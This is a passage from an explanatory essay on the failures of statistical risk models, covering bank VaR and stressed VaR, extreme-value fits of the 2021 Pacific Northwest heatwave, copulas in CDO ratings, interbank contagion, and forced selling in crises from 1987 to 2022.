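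O'Brien and Szerszen also estimated how well the banks could have forecast risk from their own profit records. They used GARCH, a family of models that, like RiskMetrics, revises its volatility forecast after every day's result. In the crisis GARCH still had too many breaches, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its breaches didn't cluster. However, it overreacted to single large losses, and because it used only the bank's total profit and loss, it couldn't show which positions were causing the risk.

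### Calibrating to the worst year on record

Regulators responded by requiring banks to keep a bad year permanently in view. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) introduced a second figure, stressed VaR, to apply from the end of 2010. The bank calculates it for today's positions, using data from a continuous 12-month period of significant financial stress that is relevant to those positions. The Committee gave 2007–2008 as an example that would suit many portfolios. Required capital became the sum of two amounts, each normally at least three times the 60-day average of the measure:

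capital = max(latest VaR, m × average VaR) + max(latest stressed VaR, m′ × average stressed VaR), with m and m′ at least 3

The rule uses ten-day losses, but the portfolio in the table above shows the proportional effect. Under the old rule, its capital would be 3 × 2.3%, or 7%, in the calm and 21% once VaR reflected the crisis, so the bank would have to triple its capital in the middle of the crisis. Adding a constant stressed VaR of 7.0% brings capital to 28% in the calm and 42% in the crisis. This costs the bank much more in good years, but its capital then has to rise by only half in the crisis.

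Stressed VaR is adequate only if the worst period has already occurred. If the next crisis is a third more volatile than the stress year, losses in the example will exceed the stressed VaR on 4% of days instead of 1%. A bank applying the rule in 2006 might have chosen 1998 or the crash of 1987. Neither year included a collapse in securities built from subprime mortgages, which were among UBS's most damaging positions. According to Gross and colleagues, current rules require the history that banks search for a stress period to include 2007, so the search covers at least one past crisis.

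Stressed VaR also loses part of VaR's purpose, because the 1% now refers to days within a repeat of the stress year, and the calculation doesn't estimate how often such a year occurs. Supervisors adjust the capital multiplier using backtests of ordinary VaR only. Gross and colleagues tested stressed VaR on S&P 500 returns from 1991 to 2020 and found very few breaches whichever model they used. But they built their stress period from the worst individual days on record rather than from 12 consecutive months, as the 2009 rule requires, so breaches were bound to be rare.

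### The heatwave of June 2021

Climate scientists deal with a better-understood form of change. They know that the planet is warming and roughly why, and they routinely include the trend in their models, but the models still failed in June 2021.

The heatwave that broke the record at Lytton in British Columbia also brought 47 °C to Portland and 42 °C to Seattle between 26 and 29 June 2021. *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* (Bercos‐Hickey, O’Brien and Wehner, 2022) reports that the heat broke regional records by up to 5 °C and that officials attributed more than 500 deaths to it. A stationary area of high pressure, or heat dome, had settled over the region. Under it, air sank and warmed, and clear skies let the sun heat the ground. Days earlier, an unusual plume of moisture had crossed the Pacific and released heat as it condensed, so the air was warm before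 it sank. Drought had also dried the soil, leaving less water to cool the surface by evaporation.

Weather forecasters predicted the extreme temperatures several days ahead. The statistical models had put them at zero probability.

Those models use a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution for the hottest day of each year. To allow for warming, analysts let its location μ rise with the amount of heat that greenhouse gases trap, and usually keep the shape ξ constant. This makes the distribution non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time. Take the earlier example with μ = 38 °C, σ = 2 °C and ξ = −0.25, which has an upper limit of 46 °C. One degree of warming raises μ to 39 °C and the limit to 47 °C. A year with a day above 45 °C becomes about 16 times as likely, going from once in about 4,100 years to once in about 260. A day above 46.5 °C, which was impossible under the old limit,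 now occurs about once in 65,000 years.

Bercos-Hickey and colleagues fitted such a distribution to each US weather station in the region, using data from 1950 to 2020. At most stations, the 2021 reading was above the estimated limit. They also simulated the heatwave with and without human-caused warming, and estimated that this warming added about 0.8 to 1 °C. If that is right, warming was too small to explain why the record was broken by 5 °C, and adding a warming trend to the model could not have accounted for the difference.

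### From 1,000 years to infinity

Researchers have published very different return periods for the event.

| Data and method | Return period of the 2021 heat |
|---|---|
| Each station separately, 1950–2020, with a warming trend | Infinite at most stations, over 2,000 years at many others |
| Average over the region, 1950–2020, with a warming trend | Infinite |
| The same regional average, with 2021 added to the data | About 1,000 years |
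| Many runs of a climate model, at places with similarly shaped temperature distributions | About 100,000 years |

World Weather Attribution, a group that analyses extreme weather within weeks of the event, produced both regional estimates. Because the 2021 value was above the limit, the group added it to the data and refitted the curve. The new curve had to extend past the new record, and it gave a return period of about 1,000 years. The group compared this with the pre-industrial climate, drawing also on climate models and expert judgment, and concluded that the heat would have been at least 150 times rarer, and "virtually impossible", without human-caused warming.

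Bercos‐Hickey and colleagues object that the refitted curve describes the data badly. In their own station records, a standard test did not reject the GEV for temperatures up to 2020, but did once they added 2021. They conclude that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution, that the warming trend does not explain it, and that the usual method supports no statement about the role of greenhouse gases. The objection to the 1,000-year figure is sound. The rejections are weaker evidence of a different distribution than they look, because a single heatwave worsened the fit at many neighbouring stations at once. A different distribution also doesn't have to mean a different climate. A heat dome arriving just after a warm plume may be a second, rare process that is absent from the records of ordinary summers, and it could have been equally rare a century ago.

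The largest estimate comes from a study by McKinnon and Simpson, summarised in *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023). The study used simulated temperatures from land areas around the world where the temperature distribution had a similar shape to the one observed in the Pacific Northwest. In the simulations, heat more than 4.5 standard deviations above average, as in 2021, occurred about once in 100,000 years at a given place. That figure depends on the climate model reproducing rare weather correctly, and it applies to a place chosen in advance. If the world's land contained 300 regions that varied independently, an event this rare would occur in one of them about every 330 years, and scientists would then study that region.

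This selection problem affects every estimate in the table. Suppose a region suffers a true 1,000-year heatwave in the 71st year of its record. Including it gives one event in 71 years, which makes such heatwaves look far too common, while leaving it out gives none in 70 years, which makes them look too rare or even impossible. The sample is biased either way, because the analyst noticed the region only after the heatwave.

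Short records also bias estimates. Zeder and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of a short observational record on the statistics of temperature extremes*, tested the usual method on climate simulations and artificial data, where they could check the results. With short records, it generally underestimated the highest temperatures to expect and so overestimated the return periods of rare heatwaves. Most short records contain nothing close to a 1,000-year event, and when ξ is negative, the fitted curve tends to end not far above the highest recorded value. The bias has grown in recent decades as the warming trend has become stronger.

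### Using the neighbours' records

If a weather station has only 70 years of data, records from nearby stations can help show what its summers could be like. Hydrologists have long "traded space for time" by pooling nearby records in this way. Zhang and colleagues applied a modern version of the method to 438 stations in the Pacific Northwest, again using only data up to 2020. Their central estimate of the upper limit was above the 2021 reading at more than 96% of stations.

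One heatwave can't show whether this works in general, and the researchers already knew what had happened in 2021. *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (Risser, 2024) reports a much broader test on 7,992 stations worldwide, each with at least 50 years of data between 1901 and 2022. A fixed rule selected readings at least four sigmas above a station's typical annual maximum. To screen out faulty thermometers, it also required some unusual heat nearby in place or time. That left 1,545 genuine readings (the results cover 1,541), which the study withheld while fitting four models to the remaining data. It then calculated, for each withheld reading, the probability that each model's upper limit was high enough to allow it.

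The table gives the share of readings for which that probability was at least 90%, and a score based on how much probability the model assigned to the withheld readings. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Parameters | Readings very likely to be possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each station alone, warming trend | 31,968 | 16.2% | −10,090 |
| Each station alone, trend plus four other climate influences | 71,928 | 11.8% | −9,470 |
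| Neighbouring stations pooled, same influences | 6,052 | 93.9% | −8,098 |
| Pooled, also allowing for heatwaves that hit neighbours together | 6,052 | 85.7% | −6,821 |

Pooling data across stations gave most of the "impossible" readings a nonzero probability. It also reduced the number of parameters, because the model requires them to vary smoothly across the map instead of estimating them separately for each station.

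A model with no upper limit would make every reading possible but would be useless for planning. The score therefore matters more than the percentages, and the last model has the best score even though its percentage is lower than that of the model above it. Single-station fits can also set the limit too high, and at some places they allow heat more than 20 sigmas above normal, which is physically implausible.

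The ranking reverses on the data used for fitting. There the simplest model did best by a standard measure that penalises complexity, and the last model did worst. An analyst who chose by that measure would have picked the model that was worst at predicting new extremes.

The test is harsher than real forecasting in one respect, because the study withheld extreme readings from every year and so left a calmer record than forecasters actually have. For example, 342 of the withheld readings came from the summer of 1936, and forecasters would have had them long before 2021. Pooling also works less well in some places. In Australia, even the best model's central estimate of the limit was high enough to allow only half of the withheld readings.

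### Is stationarity dead?

In 2008, hydrologists led by Milly argued in *Stationarity Is Dead* that climate change had undermined a basic assumption of water engineering, that rivers fluctuate within an unchanging range. Engineers had designed dams and drains on that assumption. Milly and colleagues wanted them to use models whose probabilities change over time.

Serinaldi and Kilsby replied in *Stationarity is undead* (2015) that a stationary model with realistic error margins is the safer choice unless engineers understand the mechanism behind a trend. A trend model needs extra parameters, which the analyst must estimate from the same short record, and it assumes that the chosen trend will continue throughout the life of the structure. They argued that, without that understanding, the added uncertainty can cancel out any gain from modeling the trend.

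Risser's results support part of each argument. Giving each station five more parameters, to account for influences such as El Niño and drought, improved the overall score but reduced the share of readings that were very likely to be possible under the model. Including these influences helped far more when data from neighbouring stations were also used to estimate their effects. The extra parameters are therefore justified if the analyst can find more data to estimate them.

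Rainfall standards in the United States are moving away from the assumption of stationarity, in line with Milly's argument. Engineers size storm drains with Atlas 14, a set of rainfall tables from the national weather agency NOAA that assumes stationarity. NOAA designed the successor, Atlas 15, in two volumes. The first accounts for trends in past rainfall, and the second adjusts the results using climate projections. Keeping them separate at least lets an engineer see how much of a design figure comes from measurements and how much from projections.

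### How much was change, and how much poor use of data?

In Risser's analysis of the heat readings, treating each station alone made 406 of the 1,541 readings impossible under the greenhouse-gas levels of both 1901 and 2022, based on the most probable result. The best pooled model reduced that number to 51. By the same measure, only 21 readings were possible in today's climate but impossible in that of 1901. As a rough estimate, then, most of the apparent impossibility came from ignoring data from neighbouring stations.

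Warming still matters. By the best model's estimate for a station near Nanaimo, British Columbia, which reached 38.0 °C in June 2021, such heat is about six times as likely at 2022 greenhouse-gas levels as at 1901 levels. A planner who pooled the data but ignored the trend would have badly underestimated how often to expect it.

The split is less clear for the banks. Volatility rose in 2007, but it had risen before, and UBS had last breached its VaR in 1998. The clustering of breaches at the US banks was largely a failure to use available data, since GARCH removed it using only the banks' own daily results. The excess breaches that remained under GARCH are harder to attribute. Some may reflect heavy tails or errors in the volatility forecast. Others may have occurred because the banks held securities with no earlier crisis in their price history, and there were no comparable securities whose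 data could be pooled with theirs.

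## Tail dependence: losses that occur together

UBS blamed its VaR breaches in 2008 partly on hedges that had stopped working. A hedge is a position meant to gain when another one loses. Suppose a bank owns one security and has bet against the same amount of another, equally volatile one. If the correlation between them is 0.95, the combination is about a third as risky as either security alone. If the correlation drops to 0.5, the combination is as risky as either one alone, even though neither has become more volatile. Investors who rely on diversification are instead hurt when correlations rise. Both the bank and these investors need to know how their positions will move together in a crisis, and under premise 3 they can work this out from ordinary days.

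### Same correlation, different worst days

Correlation summarizes the whole record in one number, so two pairs of assets can have the same correlation and behave very differently on their worst days. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, drew 5,000 random pairs from each of two joint distributions. In both, each variable on its own was normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation was about 0.7. The two variables exceeded 2 together 43 times in the first sample and 70 times in the second. They exceeded 3 together once in the first and five times in the second, close to the averages of about 1 and 4 for samples of this size.

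The two distributions differ only in their copula, the part of a joint distribution that links the separate ones. To see what a copula is, replace each loss with its rank, so that a loss worse than 99% of outcomes becomes 0.99. Each variable is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever its original distribution, and any remaining pattern concerns only how the two go together. The copula C is the joint distribution of these ranks. Combined with the separate distributions F and G, it gives the joint distribution H:

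H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

An analyst can estimate each asset's tail with extreme value theory and choose the copula separately, so the copula can be wrong even if every tail estimate is right.

The coefficient of tail dependence, λ, is the probability that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit of ever more extreme levels:

λ = limit, as q approaches 1, of P(Y > its q quantile | X > its q quantile)

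Many systemic risk measures also condition on a bad outcome elsewhere. For AI models that may make their errors together, the same question is how likely one model is to err when another does.

The Gaussian copula, which is the pattern of ranks in a multivariate normal distribution, has a tail dependence coefficient (λ) of zero for any correlation below 1. For example, if two jointly normal variables have a correlation of 0.5 and the first is at 4 sigma, the second averages 2 sigma with a standard deviation of 0.87, so it would be unusual but possible for the second to reach 4 sigma too. If the first is at 8 sigma, the second averages 4 sigma with the same standard deviation, and is extremely unlikely to reach 8.

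The Student t copula behaves as if all the assets shared a random level of volatility, so that on a turbulent day every asset's moves grow at once. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give the formula for a correlation ρ and ν degrees of freedom:

λ = 2 × P(T > √[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)])

Here T follows a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1.29. T exceeds 1.29 about 12.7% of the time, so λ is about 0.25. Even at zero correlation, λ is about 0.08.

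The next table shows how quickly the two copulas diverge at a correlation of 0.5. Each figure is the chance that the second asset has a day this bad, given that the first does.

| Worst share of days | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

Although its λ is zero, the Gaussian copula still captures some dependence between large losses at practical levels. When one asset has a loss at the 1% level, the other is 13 times as likely to have one as it would be if the two were independent. But under the model, diversification appears to work better as losses get larger, which is the wrong assumption for crisis planning.

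The gap widens with more assets. For five assets with pairwise correlations of 0.5, a Gaussian copula implies that all five will have one of their worst-1% days together about once in 53 years. The t copula, with the same individual risks and correlations, implies that this will happen about once in seven years.

### From mortgages to AAA bonds

The best-known test of these ideas came from the US mortgage market. Banks sold home loans to trusts, which issued bonds and used the borrowers' payments to pay the bondholders. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and divides the claims on them into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. In a typical CDO, according to Donnelly and Embrechts, the equity tranche makes up about 5% of the pool and takes the first losses. The mezzanine tranche, about 15%, takes the next losses, and the senior tranche, the remaining 80%,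 loses nothing until losses exceed about a fifth of the pool. A pool with an average rating of BBB could therefore produce a senior tranche rated AAA, the highest grade.

Pricing a tranche requires the probability of every possible number of defaults. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed working with each borrower's time until default. The analyst derives a separate distribution of that time for each borrower from market prices, then joins the distributions with a copula. The version that became standard used a Gaussian copula and one common factor:

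Zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

Zᵢ is the value of borrower i's assets, M is the state of the market, which affects all borrowers, and εᵢ is a random shock specific to borrower i. M and each εᵢ are independent and normally distributed, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' asset values. A borrower defaults if Zᵢ falls below a threshold set to match that borrower's individual default probability.

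The table below describes a very large pool of loans, each with a 3% chance of defaulting and no recovery if it does. Individual luck averages out in a pool this large, so under the Gaussian model the share of loans that default depends only on M. Only the correlation changes from row to row, and the last column uses a t copula with four degrees of freedom instead of the Gaussian copula.

| Correlation | Under 1% of loans default | Over 5% default, mezzanine loses | Over 20% default, senior loses | Senior loses, t copula |
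|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never | Never | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 16% | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 18% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 16% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 makes a loss on the senior tranche about 50 times as likely, although no individual loan becomes riskier and the mezzanine tranche is hardly affected. Senior losses depend almost entirely on borrowers defaulting together. Equity holders benefit from higher correlation because the pool more often has very few defaults.

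Small errors in the inputs therefore become large errors in the price of the senior tranche. Coval, Jurek and Stafford concluded in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation.

### Repackaging the risky tranches

The CDOs that did the most damage held mezzanine tranches of mortgage securities instead of mortgages. According to MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, the agencies rated these CDOs in two steps. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another rated the CDO, using a slightly modified version of its method for corporate debt. The second group had little data on how mortgage securities moved together, so it relied largely on judgement. In November 2001 Standard & Poor's set the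 correlation between securities backed by the same type of loan at 0.3, the figure it used for two companies in the same industry.

Even in the one-factor model, a correlation of 0.3 seems too low. A mortgage security already contains a large pool of loans, so the borrowers' individual luck mostly averages out and its losses depend mainly on the common factor. If that factor is the national housing market, mezzanine tranches of similar pools will fail at nearly the same time. Suppose each security in a CDO has a 1% chance of default. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance that more than a fifth of them default is 0.15%. If they always default together, that chance is 1%, and the AAA tranche is as likely to suffer a loss as the BBB securities inside it.

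MacKenzie and Spears list the losses on these CDOs as $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

AIG had sold protection on tranches ranked above AAA. In 2006 it described the chance of having to pay as "remote, even in severe recessionary market scenarios". That forecast was still accurate about defaults in March 2009, when AIG's main regulator reported no credit losses on those contracts. AIG nearly went bankrupt anyway, because the contracts obliged it to post collateral when the tranches fell in price or its own credit rating was cut. Donnelly and Embrechts report that it had posted $32.8 billion by the end of September 2008. AIG hadn't modelled this risk until 2007, and even a perfect copula for defaults would not have revealed it. This was a failure of premise 5, that the model covers the ways a loss can arise.

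### The formula or the inputs?

Salmon's *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) popularised the idea that Li's formula had killed Wall Street. Donnelly and Embrechts reject blaming one man or one model, but they consider the Gaussian copula too simple, chiefly because it underestimates how much defaults cluster. They argue that many companies would have avoided AAA tranches if they had tested the prices with a t copula or another copula with tail dependence. In the example above, switching to the t copula makes a senior loss almost 90 times as likely at a correlation of 0.1, but about two and a half times as likely at 0.3.

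Market prices also didn't fit the model. If the model were right, a single correlation would reproduce the prices of all the tranches of a CDO, because correlation is a property of the pool. But to match market prices, traders always needed a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the mezzanine ones. This is consistent with investors worrying about joint defaults, though one trader gave MacKenzie and Spears a more mundane explanation, that investors wouldn't bother with the paperwork for the tiny return that was fair under the model.

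Hedges based on the model failed in May 2005, after Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford. Hedge funds had sold protection on equity tranches and bought it on mezzanine tranches, in proportions calculated to offset each other. Mezzanine prices then moved in the opposite direction from what the funds expected, so the hedges added to their losses.

The flaw was already known. A 1960 proof showed that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, and Embrechts mentioned the problem in a talk at Columbia University in March 1999. During the coffee break, Li told him that he wanted to apply copulas to CDOs. By the end of 2004, all three main rating agencies were using the Gaussian model.

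One argument for blaming the inputs rather than the formula compares two groups of users. Derivatives traders at investment banks used Gaussian copulas every day to price CDOs of corporate debt. They lost money in the crisis, sometimes a billion dollars at a time, but MacKenzie and Spears found that these losses didn't threaten their banks' survival. The ruinous losses came from CDOs of mortgage securities, which the rating agencies had assessed with models from the same family. The comparison is imperfect because the housing market suffered the greater shock, but it shows that using the formula was not enough to make a bank fail.

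The agencies' estimates of individual default risk were also badly wrong. The agencies used historical default records, which for subprime mortgage securities went back only to the 1990s and covered almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. David Ingram, an actuary quoted in *Actuaries slam mortgage risk models*, said that issuing and securitising such mortgages "was tried once and it failed out of the box". In the earlier example, with the Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.3, raising each loan's default probability from 3% to 10% lifts the chance of a senior loss from 1.6% to 15%, while switching to the t copula at the original 3% lifts it only to 3.9%.

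Incentives made the errors worse. Many investment managers could buy only highly rated bonds, and anyone could download Standard & Poor's rating software. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. Such a search tends to select the securities whose risk the rating model most underestimates. The search would also have worked if the model had used a t copula, as long as the agencies published the method and the inputs remained too optimistic.

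Traders had a financial reason to keep the standard model, the Gaussian copula. With it, they could persuade accountants to recognise the expected profit on a ten-year deal immediately, which raised that year's bonus. Several specialists who disliked the model, including some who had helped develop it, kept using it.

The inputs and incentives explain more of the damage than the choice of copula. Donnelly and Embrechts partly agree, calling the modelling and stress-testing of the US housing market "totally insufficient" and a major contributor to the crisis. A copula with tail dependence would have made the AAA tranches look riskier, but the loans' default probabilities would still have been estimated during a housing boom.

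### Estimating tail dependence from few joint extremes

A risk manager who rejects the Gaussian copula still has to choose a replacement and estimate its parameters. If two assets have a correlation of 0.5, ten years of daily data should contain about three days when both have a worst-1% loss under a Gaussian copula, and about seven under a t copula with four degrees of freedom. At the 0.1% level, where the difference matters more, the expected numbers are 0.14 and 0.66, so the most likely number of such days is zero under either copula.

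Estimators of tail dependence use less extreme observations and assume that the pattern continues into the tail. Frahm and colleagues tested six estimators on simulated data. When the true λ was 0.44, five of the six gave average estimates between 0.42 and 0.45 from 5,000 observations. They then used a distribution with a correlation of 0.5 but no tail dependence, so λ was 0. The average estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 with 250 observations, and still ranged from 0.12 to 0.36 with 5,000, or 20 years of trading days.

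More data can make the error harder to notice. In the larger samples, one estimator of λ averaged 0.357 with a standard deviation of 0.01, although the true value was zero. An analyst who judged the estimator by its spread would have reported a λ between about 0.34 and 0.38.

Mistakes in modeling each variable's distribution can hide tail dependence. Frahm and colleagues simulated 3,000 pairs with heavy individual tails and strong tail dependence. When they fitted a normal distribution to each variable before examining the copula, nearly all visible sign of tail dependence disappeared. They recommend applying several estimators, tests and plots to the same data. For subprime mortgage securities, however, the data came almost entirely from years of rising house prices, so an analyst who chose a t copula in 2005 would have had to guess its degrees of freedom.

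## Systemic risk: measuring a danger that the system itself creates

Premise 4 is that measuring and managing a risk does not change it. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) compare this view of markets to roulette. No bet affects the wheel, so a gambler who records enough spins can learn the odds. They argue that markets in a crisis are closer to poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do.

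London's Millennium Bridge is an example of a system that created its own danger. Within moments of opening on 10 June 2000, it was swaying so violently that some people clung to the rails. Each walker pushes slightly to the left and then to the right. If thousands of people walk independently, those pushes should cancel out, and the chance of everyone falling into step seems negligible. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their footing at the same moment, which pushed it further. In later tests, crowds of up to 156 people hardly moved the bridge, but ten more made it wobble sharply. Someone measuring its movement with 100 people on it would have seen little sign of this.

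Danielsson and Shin use the term "endogenous risk" for danger that comes from the reactions of people inside the system, even if an outside shock such as a gust of wind sets it off.

### Three ways for many firms to fail together

In a common shock, many firms lose money at once because they own similar assets, as mortgage investors did when US house prices fell. This can happen even if the firms owe each other nothing.

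Contagion spreads through contracts. When a bank can't repay its debts, its creditors lose money, and some of them may then fail too.

Firms can also cause each other to fail without any contract between them, by reacting in the same way. If they all sell the same asset, each sale lowers the price for the rest.

The 2008 crisis combined common shocks, contagion and similar reactions among firms, but measuring each requires different information. With enough data, an analyst could estimate the effect of common shocks from past joint losses. Estimating contagion requires knowing who owes what to whom, and estimating the effect of similar reactions requires knowing how firms behave when they lose money.

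### Contagion among three banks

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out who pays whom when some firms can't pay in full. No bank pays more than it has, and its shareholders keep nothing until its creditors have all their money. In the simplest version, creditors share whatever there is in proportion to their claims. The payment pⱼ by bank j is then

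pⱼ = the smaller of p̄ⱼ and eⱼ + Σᵢ Πᵢⱼpᵢ

Here p̄ⱼ is everything bank j owes, eⱼ is the value of its outside assets, and Πᵢⱼ is the share of bank i's payments that goes to bank j. Each payment depends on the others, but Eisenberg and Noe proved that the equations always have a solution, that it is unique under mild conditions, and that a computer can find it efficiently.

Take three banks, with all figures in billions of dollars:

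| Bank | Owes other banks | Owes depositors | Outside assets | Due from other banks | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 to B | 40 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 50 to C | 50 | 45 | 60 | 5 |
| C | 20 to A | 60 | 35 | 50 | 5 |

Bank A now loses 40 on its outside assets. It has 50 left plus the 20 due from C, so it can pay only 70 of the 100 it owes, and B receives 42 instead of 60. B then has 87 to cover debts of 100, so C receives 43.5 instead of 50. C then has 78.5 to cover debts of 80, so it pays A slightly less than 20. This reduces what A can pay, and the calculation repeats until the payments settle at 69.6 for A, 86.8 for B and 78.4 for C. All three banks fail, although only A lost money on its outside assets.

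The total loss is still 40. Shareholders lose 20 and depositors lose the other 20, so the contracts have redistributed the loss without adding to it. Now suppose every failed bank also loses 10% of its remaining assets to legal fees and hurried sales. Depositors then lose 42 instead of 20.

In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young reached a similar conclusion for a wide range of shocks, finding that links between institutions add little to expected losses unless, among other conditions, the banks differ greatly in size. In the version published in 2014, they emphasised that bankruptcy costs can magnify a shock beyond simple spillovers, as can falls in the market value of a bank's debts when its credit weakens or confidence disappears.

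The model needs a complete list of debts between banks, which outsiders don't have. The entries must also be accurate, because C fails by only 1.5 in the first round of the example, and a small error in one entry could change the list of failed banks.

### How a limit on risk can force a crash

Many funds and trading desks work under a VaR limit. In *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe how falling prices in a crisis raise measured risk, which makes traders under these limits cut their positions, and how their sales hurt everyone else who holds the same assets.

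Suppose a group of funds together holds $100 billion of one security, whose daily price changes have had a standard deviation of 1%. Under a normal distribution, their 99% VaR is $2.33 billion, which is exactly their limit. They estimate volatility with the RiskMetrics formula, which gives the latest day a weight of 6%. Assume also that every $5 billion of sales in a day lowers the price by 1%. Bad news then lowers the price by 3%.

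| Day | Price change | Value of holdings | Estimated volatility | Holdings the limit allows | Sales the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0% | $97.0bn | 1.22% | $82.2bn | $14.8bn |
| 2 | −3.0% | $79.8bn | 1.38% | $72.2bn | $7.5bn |
| 3 | −1.5% | $71.1bn | 1.39% | $71.8bn | None |

News caused only the first day's fall. The price ended 7.3% lower, and the funds' own sales caused more than half of that drop. The result is the same whether people or AI trading systems apply the limit, as long as they react alike.

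A single fund that held $1 billion of the security and followed the same rule would sell about $150 million, which would move the price by 0.03%. Premise 4 is a good approximation for that fund acting alone. It fails when many funds with the same positions follow the same rule, and no fund can tell from its own books whether that is happening.

Supervisors have sometimes recognised that their own rules can have this effect. British life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended the test for several weeks. Enforcing it could have pushed insurers into selling shares as prices fell.

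### Forced selling in 1987, 1998, 2007 and 2022

The crash of October 1987 offers unusually direct evidence because investigators later estimated how much selling was pending. Danielsson and Shin take the figures from the Brady Commission, the official US inquiry. Funds with about $100 billion, around 3% of the market's value, were using "portfolio insurance", a set of rules for selling shares as prices fell, designed to imitate an option that guarantees a minimum price. The market fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. By then the rules called for about $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion.

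That left roughly $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday. No analysis of past prices, including the extreme value model fitted to prices up to that Friday, could have revealed this backlog, because it depended on the funds' positions and rules.

**Long-Term Capital Management, 1998.** The hedge fund LTCM bought bonds that looked cheap and bet against very similar ones that looked expensive, expecting the two prices to converge. Its success attracted imitators, including the trading desks of large investment banks. As more traders made the same bets, the price gaps narrowed and profits shrank, so traders borrowed more. Danielsson and Shin date the turning point to around 6 July 1998, when the investment bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its bond arbitrage desk. Traders who unwound such positions moved prices against everyone who still held them, and lenders demanded more collateral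 from those with losses.

Russia defaulted in August. LTCM had little money there, but according to Bookstaber, investors who did have large borrowed positions in Russia raised cash by selling whatever else they could, including Danish mortgage bonds. LTCM was heavily exposed to those. (Bookstaber gives an odder example from 1980, when the Hunt family had to meet demands for cash on its silver holdings and sold cattle investments, so for a while the silver and cattle markets moved together.)

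At the start of 1998, LTCM's assets were about 25 times its capital. At that ratio, a 2% fall in the assets would wipe out half the capital, and the fund would have to sell about half its assets to get back to 25 times.

Danielsson and Shin argue that the collapse was not bad luck, because so many imitators and so much borrowing made it close to certain once some small shock arrived. A single case can't support that much confidence. Frightened investors everywhere wanted the safest bonds that autumn, which would have widened many of the same price gaps without any crowding, although the Danish sales are harder to explain by that demand.

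**Quantitative equity funds, August 2007.** In this episode, the effects of forced selling are easier to distinguish from the effects of news. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' books, so they simulated a similar but simple strategy that bought the previous day's losing shares and bet against the winners. It lost about 7% between Tuesday 7 and Thursday 9 August, then gained about 6% on the Friday. The S&P 500 ended the week higher.

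Bad news about companies rarely reverses within days, but prices that forced sales have pushed down tend to recover when the selling stops. Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold its positions quickly and that others with similar holdings had then cut theirs. Goldman Sachs's remark that month about overlapping trades supports this inference. So does the fall in the strategy's average daily profit, from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, which meant that funds could keep up their returns only by borrowing more, as LTCM's imitators had.

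**British pension funds, September 2022.** On 23 September the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the prices of its bonds (gilts) fell steeply. Within days the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by more than a percentage point. Many pension schemes held gilts through funds that used borrowed money. Gilts rise in value when interest rates fall, which helps offset the rise in the cost of the pensions the schemes have promised.

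Suppose a fund holds £300 million of long gilts and has £100 million of its own capital. A one-point rise in yields cuts the price of such bonds by very roughly 20%. The gilts are then worth £240 million and the capital falls to £40 million, so the fund's leverage rises from three times to six. Unless its investors quickly supply more cash, the fund must sell half its gilts to return to three. Many funds were in this position in the same week, all selling the same bonds.

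The Bank of England started buying long gilts on 28 September and eventually bought £19.3 billion. Thirty-year yields fell by about one percentage point on the first day, although the government had not yet withdrawn its tax cuts. Such a quick recovery suggests that forced selling, on top of the budget news, had driven much of the earlier fall in gilt prices. The pension schemes weren't becoming insolvent, because higher yields reduce the value of promised pensions. Many schemes were better funded on paper while their gilt funds were running out of cash.

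Any rule that makes investors sell after losses can start the loop, whether it is a VaR limit, a lender's demand for collateral or a portfolio insurance formula. The selling in 1987 and 2022 did not require a VaR model.

### Systemic risk measures from share prices

After 2008, researchers wanted to measure each firm's part in a systemic event. Share prices were an obvious starting point because they are public, updated frequently and available for every listed firm.

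Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, define CoVaR as the VaR of the whole financial system, given the state of one firm. At the 99% level it is the number that satisfies

P(system's loss ≤ CoVaR | firm i's loss = its own VaR) = 99%

The measure they use most is the change in CoVaR, written ΔCoVaR. It is the CoVaR when the firm is in distress minus the CoVaR when the firm is having a median week. Their usual estimate is

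ΔCoVaRᵢ = βᵢ × (VaRᵢ − median lossᵢ)

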